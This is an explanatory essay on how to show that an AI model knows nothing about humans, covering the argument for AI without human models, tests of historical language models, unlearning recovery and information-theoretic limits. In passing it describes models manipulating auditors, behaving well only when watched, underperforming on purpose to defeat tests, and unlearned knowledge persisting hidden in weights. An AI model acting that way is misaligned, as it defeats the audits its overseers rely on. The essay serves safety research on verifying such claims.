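# Showing that an AI model knows nothing about humans: evidence from its training data and evidence from tests

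## What it means to say that a model knows nothing about humans

Today's best-known AI systems learned from text, images and video that people made, so they hold a great deal of information about people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have argued for work on systems that could design machines or prove theorems while knowing little or nothing about humans. They hope such a system would be poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate anyone. Whoever builds one needs to defend a knowledge-absence claim, which is the claim that a model does not know a stated set of facts. Asking a model is often enough to show that it knows something, but it is harder to show that it doesn't, and the evidence required depends on what "knows" and "nothing" mean.

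### How a model comes to know anything

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, inside a program that turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), each weight is the strength of a connection between two simple processing units in a network. An algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the model makes a mistake on an example, so that the model does slightly better next time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, called the training data. Before pretraining, developers may run a filter, a program that removes documents they do not want the model to learn from. In post-training, they train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, or let it produce answers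 and adjust the weights to favour those that earn a high reward, a numerical score often based on human raters' judgements.

Each of these stages is a channel, a route by which information can enter the model. A filter that removed every mention of people from the pretraining text would not remove the influence of the people who later rated the model's answers according to their own tastes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A model's provenance is the documented record of everything that shaped it, above all its training data.

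### The case for AI without models of humans

The best-known case for building AI without models of humans is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. It looked at proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Nearly all the practical proposals had the system learn what people want from their statements, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant used "human models" for whatever a system learns in this way, and also for imitations of other parts of human thinking. They wanted more researchers to try building safe systems without human models.

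Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an audit gives less reason to trust a system if the system models humans. Suppose engineers want an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They run it in isolation on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour, and the engineers must decide whether to trust the system with the real city. They can only check the designs with their own judgement. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may fit its designs to that judgement as well as to the city's needs, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.

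Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs a system produces are good, and that engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design is good 90% of the time. If the system has learned to please them, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs, an approved design is good only about 53% of the time, and the engineers learn much less from the same work. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, which is the average number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. The more mutual information a system's outputs have with human judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose mark then measures skill at exams more than grasp of the subject.

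They admit that leaving humans out does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject a bad design, repair the system and try again are also selecting, over many rounds, for designs that get past them. But they think this pressure is weaker, because it acts between versions of the system and less often, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its judges directly.

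The second argument is about bugs. An AGI may come out slightly different from what its designers intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that such errors not involve human preferences. They list three ways for this to go wrong:

- The system may pursue a wrongly encoded goal without limit. If someone has put a minus sign where a plus should be, a system that cares about puzzles is a smaller disaster than one that cares about human wellbeing. OpenAI had a harmless version of this error in 2019, when a bug reversed the reward while it was post-training its language model GPT-2 and the model learned to produce exactly the text that raters had marked lowest.
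- The system may hide its activity, break into secure systems or manipulate its operators, all of which get easier with a good psychological model of them. The post puts it in one sentence: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."
- Third parties may threaten what the system values in order to extort something from it, which is worse if those values are ours.

The paper gives less weight to two further worries, that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict people might develop agent-like parts with aims of their own. It also suggests a possible remedy, which is to train an AI in a computer-generated virtual world, where it seems much less likely to form models of humans than if it were trained on human text and video.

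Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment that he accepted much of the reasoning but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that it takes information to select the behaviour people want from all those a system could have. Each bit halves the candidates, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. An instruction such as "prefer plans with little side effect" supplies only a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits about what people want, and a system with that many bits understands people well, whether or not anyone meant it to. Avoiding human models therefore reduces performance. Shah thought a developer could accept that loss only if all developers coordinated, or if one were far enough ahead to stop the rest. In the second case, its system would have to help change the world without being able to predict how society would respond, which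 he considered unlikely.

He later applied the same point to the audits. An audit checks whether a design suits human preferences, so a system that passes must hold some information about them. He is right, but this weakens the audit argument less than it seems to, because knowing that short journeys and reliable trains are good is very different from knowing what makes an engineer stop checking. Another commenter observed that transit is an easy case, because a few measures that do not mention people's opinions cover most of what makes a network good. General human values cannot be described so briefly.

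When Shah and Garrabrant discussed this again in 2021, Garrabrant gave a reason that he thought was stronger than those in the post. An overseer who looks inside a system has some chance of telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Telling harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones seemed nearly hopeless to him, so he wanted to draw the line between physics and people instead. Shah agreed that some scientific work needs little knowledge of humans, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. He doubted that this was true of scientific reasoning in general. Garrabrant thought the chance of success was low, but high enough to deserve attention.

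### Three readings of "knows nothing"

Both sides of that debate describe systems as either modeling humans or not, though Shah preferred a scale. Someone defending the claim that an actual model "knows nothing about humans" could mean at least three things by it.

It can mean that the weights hold no information about humans. Mutual information gives this an exact form. Let F be the fact in question and W the weights. Then

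I(W; F) = H(F) − H(F | W),

where H(F) is the uncertainty about F, in bits, before anyone looks at the weights, and H(F | W) is the uncertainty that remains after a perfect reader has studied them. If the makers of a model could have any of eight equally likely body plans, H(F) is 3 bits. Weights that always let the reader rule out four of the eight leave 2 bits, so they hold 1 bit about the makers' bodies. On this reading the claim is true only when the difference is zero, which is a very demanding standard, since Kumar and Garrabrant themselves remark that even abstract puzzles carry some trace of whoever designed them. In 2021 Garrabrant warned against using mutual information as the test of whether a system models humans. A participant in the same discussion suggested counting only what remains after physics and other background facts, which would at least stop a model from failing the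 test because it knows that objects fall.

The claim can also mean that the model cannot use whatever knowledge its weights hold. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures something close to this difference between holding knowledge and using it. The paper compares two ways of ranking candidate answers to factual questions in three language models. External methods rely on what a model expresses in its outputs, and internal methods draw on the computation inside it. The paper uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where some internal method ranks the answers more accurately than any external one. In all three models the internal method found more knowledge, by 40% on average in relative terms, so a model's answers can understate what its weights contain. The questions covered ordinary facts that nobody had tried to keep out of the models, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how large the gap would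 be in a model built to be ignorant. The result also doesn't show that the model itself could use the extra knowledge, because the researchers' method extracted it.

Researchers do not agree on how much a model must get right before it counts as knowing a fact, and *Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that they use the word "knowledge" haphazardly. Under one common definition, from Fabio Petroni and colleagues in 2019, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But models often give inconsistent answers when the same sentence is reworded, and it is odd to say that a model knows which Miami club Lionel Messi plays for if it does not know that he lives in Miami. A stricter definition would also require the model to handle every rewording and the related facts. Anyone who claims that a model lacks knowledge should instead use the loosest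 definition and show that the model fails even that. A model that answers nine rewordings out of ten would fail the strict definition, and its developer could then truthfully report that it "does not know" something it could use nearly every time.

On the remaining reading, the claim means that the model could not work the fact out, even with time to reason and whatever information it meets in use. Having no information about humans in the weights does not guarantee this. The engineers in the transit example must eventually give their system the real city's data, and a table of journeys to work describes the people who make them. In 2021, Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system that knew only science would not plot against people it knew nothing about. But he worried that a far more capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get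 them, and learn about humans very quickly.

The safety arguments require that the model can neither use facts about humans nor work them out. Weights that contained no information about humans would be excellent evidence that it cannot use such facts, and weaker evidence that it cannot work them out. The arguments do not require such weights, though, because information that the model can never use does not help it fool an engineer.

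### Four kinds of fact

The word "humans" is as vague as "knows". The facts a developer might want to keep from a model fall into four kinds, which differ in what a model could do with them.

| Kind of fact | Examples | What it would help a model do |
|---|---|---|
| That someone built the model | It has a maker; its tasks were chosen; someone may be checking its answers | Behave differently under observation, or look for a way around the observer |
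| What kind of creature its makers are | They have bodies, live in groups, sleep, and see a narrow band of light | Guess at its makers' needs, limits and likely tools |
| How human minds work and how to influence them | People trust confident explanations; they tire; they fear losses | Write outputs that win approval without deserving it |
| Particular people and events | The name of a laboratory's director; the outcome of an election | Aim deception or pressure at a specific person or institution |

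A model could know one kind of fact about humans and not the others. If a filter removed every name, date and place from the training text but left the novels in, the model would know nothing about any living politician but a good deal about traits such as vanity. The audit argument would not apply to this model at all, because knowledge of how people judge is what weakens the transit engineers' check. A model might also not know what humans are and still conclude that something set its problems. A participant in the 2021 discussion worried that a system able to reason about agents in general might attack whoever was running it, even without knowing they were human. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents is already dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people.

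An exchange in the comments on the 2019 post shows why the list has to be specific. One commenter thought it generally infeasible to avoid modelling humans, because practically every concept people use is implicitly human, with quantum field theory only possibly an exception. His example was measuring an AI's side effects without reference to people. Such a measure has to ignore some differences between states of the world, and people choose which ones according to what they care about. Another commenter replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, and that independence from humans was not a goal in itself. On this view, a definition that implies only fundamental physics is safe is wrong, and should be repaired by going back to the concrete reasons for wanting the model ignorant. The first commenter answered that the trade-off would remain under any definition. He also feared that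 developers who reduced the total amount of human modelling would end up with systems that modelled humans less, but in implicit ways that are hard to understand.

A claim that a model knows nothing about humans must name the facts the model lacks. If every concept shaped by humans counts as knowledge of humans, then every useful model has some, and the claim is false before anyone has examined the model. If the claim covers a stated set of facts, chosen because a particular hazard depends on them, it can be true of a model that has learned to measure distances in metres. Concepts shaped by humans are still a good guide to how this narrower claim could fail. "This model knows nothing about humans" is too vague to defend. A developer could instead claim that "this model cannot state, use or infer what makes a human reviewer approve a faulty design", which could be right or wrong and which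 others could try to refute.

A developer who has stated the claim that precisely can support it with two arguments. The input-side argument is that the model lacks the knowledge because nothing that went into the model contained it. The output-side argument is that tests of the model's outputs failed to bring the knowledge out, so the model lacks it.

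## The argument from failed tests

Anyone who can put questions to a model can make the output-side argument, whereas the input-side argument needs records that often only the developer holds. The output-side argument has three premises:

1. Testers tried to get the model to show that it knows X.
2. If the model had known X, the tests would probably have shown it.
3. The tests did not show it.

If all three premises hold, the model probably does not know X. An examiner reasons the same way about a student who cannot give the date of a battle. But the examiner has good grounds for the detection premise, because the student understands the question, wants to pass and has answered other questions. Testers of a language model have to establish the equivalent facts about the model.

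Historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, show how the argument works in practice. Their makers defend a claim much like the one about humans, that a model lacks a large body of facts because a filter kept them out. These facts are also easy to check, since a question about 1969 usually has an agreed answer, unlike most questions about human nature.

### What the testers asked

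In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HISTORY-EVENT to test such models. They turned all 2,344 events on Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries into questions that ask whether the model knows of the event, what it was and in what year it took place. They dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. Of the remaining 2,148, they kept the 1,744 for which Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave the right year and showed that it knew the event. Gemini later marked the historical models' answers.

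The test therefore covers events that are famous enough for a Wikipedia timeline and that one modern model knows, a bias that Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the test would miss subtler contamination, such as social values from after 1913. This matters a good deal for the claim that a model knows nothing about humans, because knowing how to win a reviewer's trust is quite different from knowing a date. A model could fail every question in a psychology exam and still write reports that reviewers approve too easily.

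Testers also have to test the whole system that people use, not only the model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either a model trained on pre-1931 text or a modern one, to see whether the conversation changed their view of the past. For such work, they require the cutoff to hold throughout that system, because prompts, search tools and safety components can all bring in later information. They add that testers cannot establish this by asking the model or by instructing it to stay in its period.

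A model's own statements about what it knows are generally poor evidence. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model of classical Chinese and found that its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 2.39 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones. So the model had learned something about which events happened. Yet it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it knew about than on questions it didn't, a pattern the paper calls a "humility paradox", apparently because such phrases are rhetorical in classical texts. An answer of "I do not know" from such a model would have been almost no evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

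The premise that the tests did not show X depends on the marking rule. Luo and colleagues use two. The strict rule requires the correct year and some correct information not already in the question, while the relaxed rule requires only the information. They treat the strict score as a lower bound on what a model recalls and the relaxed score as an upper bound. Anyone claiming that a model lacks some knowledge should report the relaxed score, just as they should use the looser definition of knowledge.

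However, a relaxed rule also lets in lucky guesses. A negative control, meaning a question whose answer the model cannot have learned, shows how often that happens. *TEMPO* (2026), which measures whether models use information from after a given date, tested its leakage measure on questions whose answers appeared only after the models' training data ended. The measure wrongly detected leakage in at most 0.7% of cases. But the models still predicted 65% to 71% of legal outcomes correctly, because older precedents help predict newer decisions. A correct answer to such a question therefore does not prove leakage.

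### Whether the tests could have shown it

To support the detection premise, testers need a positive control, which is a fact the model is known to have been trained on. They use it to check that the test can detect knowledge at all. HISTORY-EVENT includes hundreds of approximate positive controls, because the model could have read about any event from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues insist that recall of later events can measure leakage only in a model that can recall earlier ones.

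The table gives their results for seven models and adds a final column, which the next paragraphs explain. Instruction tuning is post-training on examples of requests and good answers. For the tuned TypewriterLM, the table uses the version trained on the larger set of examples.

| Model and cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, relaxed | Chance of missing five leaked facts |
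|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM, 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Mr. Chatterbox, 1899 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913, before instruction tuning | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 96% |
| Talkie, 1930, before instruction tuning | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 86% |
| GPT-1900, 1900, after instruction tuning | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 75% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913, after instruction tuning | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 73% |
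| Talkie, 1930, after instruction tuning | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 12% |

TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, recalled none of 1,350 later events under either rule. Under the strict rule, it also recalled none of the 394 events that its training data could have covered. Its clean score on later events is therefore no evidence that its training data were clean, since it might well have scored the same after training on a complete history of the twentieth century. Across the table, the two models that recall least of what their training data could have covered have the cleanest scores on later events under the relaxed rule, and the model that recalls most has the worst.

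Suppose five facts from after the cutoff leaked into a model's training data, and the test asks about all five. If the model recalls each fact it has read with probability r, the chance that it recalls none of the five is (1 − r)⁵. For Talkie before instruction tuning, r is 0.029 and this chance is about 86%. After tuning, r is 0.345 and the chance falls to about 12%. It would fall below 5% with eight leaked facts for the tuned model and about a hundred for the untuned one. A test of the untuned model could therefore be expected to detect a large leak but would probably miss a small one.

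This calculation assumes that the model recalls each fact independently. But a single misdated volume probably leaks several facts at once, and a model may have learned that volume well or hardly at all. In the extreme case, where the tuned Talkie recalls either all five facts or none, the chance of missing all five is 65.5% rather than 12%.

It also assumes that the model recalls a leaked fact as readily as a common one, which almost certainly overestimates its recall of leaked facts. The controls are famous events that older books mention often, while a leaked fact may occur only once. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Carlini and colleagues that a model memorises more of a text the more often the text is duplicated in its training data. If the tuned Talkie recalled leaked facts at a tenth of its usual rate, it would miss all five about 84% of the time. Testers can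 reduce this problem by choosing controls that are as rare in the permitted data as a leak would be.

The controls are also imperfect. Luo and colleagues note that a model might answer a question about 1805 correctly because it read a modern account of that year, and this contamination would make the test look more sensitive to the permitted text than it is.

### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning raised Talkie's recall from 2.9% to 34.5%, and the reason affects what can be concluded from the 12%. A model straight from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question or a paragraph of textbook prose. Tuning teaches it to answer, so knowledge already in the weights starts to appear in its outputs. If this explanation is right, the tuned model's recall is a fair guide to what the test can detect.

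But tuning is also a channel, and it could itself have taught some of what the test measured. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe three rounds:

- They drew requests and answers from works published before 1931, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia contains the dates of battles and treaties, so this round may have taught Talkie some of the very events that served as positive controls.
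- They then rewarded the answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated higher. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A judge that knows modern history can favour correct answers over incorrect ones, and each such choice passes on a little of what the judge knows.
- Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6, so a modern model helped to write the training text.

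Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After training with such feedback, a smaller version wrote in listicles.

The first round of tuning weakens the calculation most. If tuning repeated the facts from before 1931 but not the leaked ones, 34.5% measures how well Talkie recalls facts it was taught twice, and it would less often recall a fact that leaked into pretraining.

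TypewriterLM, the model Luo and colleagues trained themselves, gives some idea of how much tuning can raise recall without teaching a model many new facts. They tuned one version on 1,030 examples, nearly all with answers restricted to words from documents written before 1913. Strict recall rose from 0.9% to 3.6%, and relaxed recall from 6.1% to 20.5%, or from about 35 events to about 118. It seems unlikely that a thousand examples taught the model eighty events from a Wikipedia timeline, so most of that gain probably came from better elicitation. The same inference is weaker for Talkie, whose tuning was heavier and involved modern models throughout. One remedy would be to remove the tested events from the tuning examples and measure recall again.

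Testers could also use the second model that the Talkie team released. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it has the same architecture as Talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on modern web text. If this model, after the same tuning, could answer the questions about events after 1930, testers would know that a model of that size can answer them when its training data covers those events.

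All of this is easier for historical models than it would be for a model that knows nothing about humans. Questions about 1850 and 1950 have the same form, so one can serve as a control for the other. Questions about human psychology have no such counterpart. The nearest control might be questions about animal behaviour, if the training data included it, but the testers would then have to argue that a test that can detect knowledge of wolf packs could also detect knowledge of committees.

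### A test that does not need an answer

Luo and colleagues also used a measure that works on models too weak to answer questions. They gave each model the description and year of an event and calculated how improbable the model had found that text. They call the result surprisingness and express it in bits per byte:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × length in bytes).

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each fragment. Dividing the NLL by ln 2 converts it into bits, and dividing by the text's length in bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable. A 100-byte description with an NLL of 83 scores about 1.2. Lower scores mean that the model predicted the text better.

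Talkie's average before tuning was 1.138 for events up to its cutoff and 1.605 for later ones. TypewriterLM's rose from 1.235 to 1.604. The average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modern Meta model that has presumably read about nearly all of these events, stayed roughly flat across the decades. TimeCapsuleLLM's average also rose, from 1.650 to 1.960, which is some evidence that it had not read much later text, although its answers provided no such evidence.

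This is still only an average. If nine in every thousand later events had leaked and their scores had dropped from 1.6 to 1.1, the average would fall by less than 0.005, too little to notice. Surprisingness also depends on vocabulary, since descriptions of recent events contain words that are rare in the old books the model was trained on. Luo and colleagues conclude that the measure cannot rule out leakage.

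Talkie shows that a model can fail a test of later knowledge and still have some of it. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprisingness rose clearly after 1930, most steeply in the 1950s and 1960s, but they also report that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version, about half the size, named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, though with some wrong dates. The tuned Talkie answered none of 1,025 later questions under the strict rule, yet Luo and colleagues print a reply from a previous run in which it placed the start of the New Deal in 1933. The strict score alone would have suggested that the filter had worked perfectly.

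More attempts at each question would help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Inside-Out* found that models hold more knowledge than appears in their answers. In some cases, a model's internal computation ranked the correct answer first every time, yet the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. A model that underperformed on purpose could also defeat any test that depends on its cooperation.

### Knowledge that came back

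Testers of historical models usually have to guess whether a model contains a given fact. Research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, avoids this problem because the researchers start with a model that has the knowledge. They alter it until ordinary tests no longer detect the knowledge, then look for it in other ways. If they find it, the ordinary tests missed it.

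Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this mainly with Llama 3, then Meta's newest open models. They tried three unlearning methods. The first trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while training it normally on other text. The second, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful prompts. The third trains the model on wrong answers. The first two lowered the model's accuracy substantially, and the third lowered it less.

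They had prepared sets of facts in which no fact helps anyone guess another, such as the years in which major events of the twentieth century happened. They split each set into five parts, retrained the altered model on four of them, 628 multiple-choice questions in all, and tested it on the 157 questions of the remaining part. Retraining could restore the habit of answering such questions, but it could not supply the answers to questions it did not include. Their measure was

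recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. The sets covered dates, general exam questions and hazardous technical knowledge. Most of the knowledge that had appeared to be gone in the tests was still in the weights.

They also checked that retraining on some facts doesn't teach a model the others, as any test of this kind should. They invented random names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the pairs. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, against 25% for guessing among four options. When they taught a model the birth years and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is about what a model with no knowledge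 of the birth years would get, so these two methods may have removed the knowledge.

A test that works on planted facts may not work on facts that a model picked up in pretraining, which can make planted facts unreliable as positive controls. The tester can be certain that the model has seen facts planted through extra training, but these seem to behave differently from pretrained ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that unlearning destroyed planted knowledge much faster than pretrained knowledge.

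In one experiment, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide particular birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But they expect the method could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. It also works only for facts that are independent of one another. That rules out skills such as coding, and it would make the method hard to use for knowledge of how people think, where one fact usually helps in guessing another.

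Other tests had done worse on the same kind of model. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, found little of the knowledge in models treated with RMU, although users could still get it out with specially written prompts. Tests that examine a model's internal activity can therefore miss knowledge the model has.

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Some recovery methods give no hint of the missing content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material when someone trains them further on harmless data that does not contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses, and found that training on unrelated clauses brought an erased clause back. This training moved the weights back almost exactly along the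 line of the erasure, largely undoing it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions needing several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. For example, a model may fail to name a laboratory's director when asked directly, but give the name when asked where the director studied.

### What a success and a failure are worth

A single correct answer is enough to refute the claim that a model lacks some knowledge, provided that the answer is too specific to be a guess and was marked correctly. The early Talkie's reply about Roosevelt proves that this version knew something from after 1930, however many questions it failed afterwards.

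Failures have no comparable force, and the support they give can be calculated. Let q be the probability, before any test, that the model holds the facts in question, and let m be the probability that the tests would miss them if it did. Assuming that the tests never report knowledge that is not there, the probability that the model still holds the facts after every test has failed is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

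Suppose someone sets q, the probability that five later facts leaked into a model, at 0.5. If the tuned Talkie fails on all five, and the 12% estimate of m is right, the probability of a leak drops to about 11%. If the untuned Talkie fails on all five, the probability drops only to 46%. For TimeCapsuleLLM, m is 1 as far as anyone can measure, so the probability stays at 50% however many questions the testers ask.

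## The argument from what went into the model

Failed tests leave open the possibility that a model knows more than it showed. The input-side argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves. An examiner would be arguing this way if she had a list of every book a student had read and every lesson he had attended, and the battle came up in none of them. To show that a model lacks knowledge of X, the argument needs four premises:

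1. The training data held nothing about X.
2. No other channel carried X into the model.
3. The model cannot infer X from what the developers left in the data.
4. The model cannot derive X by reasoning alone.

The next four sections test these premises in order. Suppose X is the fact that the model's makers sleep. A developer can delete every document that mentions sleep, but the people who rate the model's answers might reward a friendly "good night", which could convey the fact anyway. Timestamps on the remaining documents may show that hardly anyone writes at four in the morning. A model trained on enough biology might also infer that animals like its makers probably need regular rest.

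### A limit on what the weights can hold

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives premises 1 to 3 an exact form. Write the weights as

W = f(D, A, R).

D is the training data. A is the design, meaning everything else that people or programs decided, including the architecture, the tokenizer and the rewards. R is the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order in which the model sees examples, and f is the training procedure. As before, F stands for the facts about humans, H(F) for the uncertainty about them in bits, and I for mutual information. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, then gives

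I(F; W) ≤ I(F; D, A).

The left side is the number of bits of information about humans in the weights. The right side is the number of bits a perfect reader could learn about humans from the data and the design together. Training cannot add to this information, though it can lose some of it.

To see why, imagine someone who already has the data and a full description of the design. She could calculate the weights herself if she knew the seed, so the weights can tell her something new only about the seed. The seed has nothing to do with humans, so she learns nothing more about humans from the weights. Someone who has only the weights cannot be better informed than she is. In symbols,

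I(F; W) ≤ I(F; D, A, W) = I(F; D, A) + I(F; W | D, A) = I(F; D, A),

because the term I(F; W | D, A), the information that the weights add for someone who has D and A, is zero.

For example, let F be whether the makers sleep, with both answers equally likely beforehand, so H(F) is 1 bit. The training data carry time stamps. If the makers sleep, the stamps show a daily gap in 90% of cases. If they do not, a gap still appears in 10% of cases for some other reason, such as nightly power cuts. Someone who reads the stamps can therefore guess F correctly 90% of the time, and the stamps hold 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits about F. Suppose the model's design adds no information about F, and in one training run out of five the weights record the opposite of what the stamps showed. Someone who reads the weights guesses correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the weights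 hold about 0.17 bits. Training lost about two thirds of the information. A better learner might have kept all of it, but no learner could have ended up with more than 0.53 bits.

The proof requires the seed to be independent of humans, and ordinary practice can break this condition. If developers train ten models from ten seeds and release the one people like best, their choice can carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about what people like, so the choice of seed then belongs in A.

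The right side is zero only if the data and the design would have been equally likely had humans been different. Human-written text cannot meet this condition. Data from a simulated world could come much closer, as Kumar and Garrabrant hoped, although people still write the simulation.

### What the limit guarantees

The inequality covers every possible test, because a test is a procedure applied to the weights, and such a procedure cannot add information about humans unless the tester supplies it. If the right side is 0.01 bits and F is a yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely, someone with only the weights can guess F correctly at most about 56% of the time. Retraining of the kind that Deeb and Roger used on unlearned models would not help, because there would be almost nothing to recover.

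The inequality also holds however capable the model is, because the proof assumes nothing about f. It does not include the probability that a test misses existing knowledge. That probability rises as models get better at hiding what they know, which weakens the argument from failed tests.

It describes only the weights, however, and people use a model by giving it text. For a model in use, the right side must also include the prompts, such as the real city's data in the transit example.

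Google has released VaultGemma, a small language model with a narrower guarantee of the same general kind. Google trained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the announcement of the model, explains that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". Its response to any query will be statistically similar to that of a model that never saw the sequence.

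"Essentially" and "similar" are imprecise here. The guarantee has a parameter, ε, of at most 2, which means that, apart from a tiny extra allowance, seeing the sequence can multiply the probability of any given response by at most e² ≈ 7.4. A response that would otherwise come up 1% of the time could come up about 7% of the time. The technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), adds that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and that the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. For seven copies, the permitted factor rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee gives practically no protection to a sequence repeated that often.

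Sinha and McKenna also state that the model will generally be able to supply a fact if many sequences contain information about it. Nearly everything people write contains information about humans, so this kind of guarantee could not support the claim that a model knows nothing about them. But it shows that a developer can, by controlling how the training data affect the weights, guarantee something about queries nobody has thought of yet.

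### What the limit leaves open

Mutual information measures how much evidence reduces uncertainty, so it is zero for any fact that a perfect reasoner would already be certain of. For example, 2⁶¹ − 1 is necessarily prime, so H(F) is zero for that fact, and so is its mutual information with any set of weights. A model could prove the theorem and recite it on request without violating the inequality. The same is true of any fact about humans that can be derived from logic, or from physics that the model was allowed to learn and the calculation assumes. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about reasoning, which cannot come from information theory.

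A small number of bits can also do a lot of harm. In the sleep example, the weights held only 0.17 bits, but this raised a reader's guesses from 50% correct to 74%. Whether someone is checking the model's answers is a yes-or-no fact, so knowing it for certain takes at most one bit. A model that knew it could behave well only when someone was watching. Even a limit of "less than one bit about humans" would let a model be nearly certain whether it was being checked.

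Mutual information is also an average. Suppose the training data have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a complete 1,000-bit dossier on the makers, and otherwise contain nothing about them. The mutual information is then 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 bit, the same as if the data always revealed one yes-or-no fact. A developer would probably want to know which case applied.

Finally, the data and the design together can reveal information that neither reveals alone. For example, the training data might contain a column of ones and zeros that records whether the makers sleep, and the program that loads the data might contain a table stating whether 1 means yes or no. If both meanings are equally likely, the column and the table each hold 0 bits about sleep, but together they hold 1 bit. So finding no information in either channel separately does not show that the right side of the inequality is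 zero.

### The other channels, and who chose them

Luo and colleagues took great care to keep information about the world after 1913 out of TypewriterLM, but modern people and programs still made several of the choices that shaped it.

| Channel | Who chose it for TypewriterLM | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer vocabulary | An algorithm, working on the old texts that Luo and colleagues collected | Which words and parts of words were common |
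| Rule for splitting text before tokenization | OpenAI, whose published rule the team reused | Conventions of modern writing |
| Post-training examples | Claude Opus wrote instructions to match the old answers, and human annotators reviewed them | Modern ideas about what people ask |
| AI judge | A language model that ranked and filtered the examples | Modern taste in answers |
| Architecture | Meta, whose Llama 3 design the team followed | Assumptions about the kind of data the model will meet |
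| Tuned settings | Luo and colleagues | What works well for learning from human text |

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes how to use the finished list of merges to estimate how much of the sample came from each category of text. Each merge must have been the most common pair when it was made, which rules out some mixtures of source text, and combining these constraints gives the estimate.

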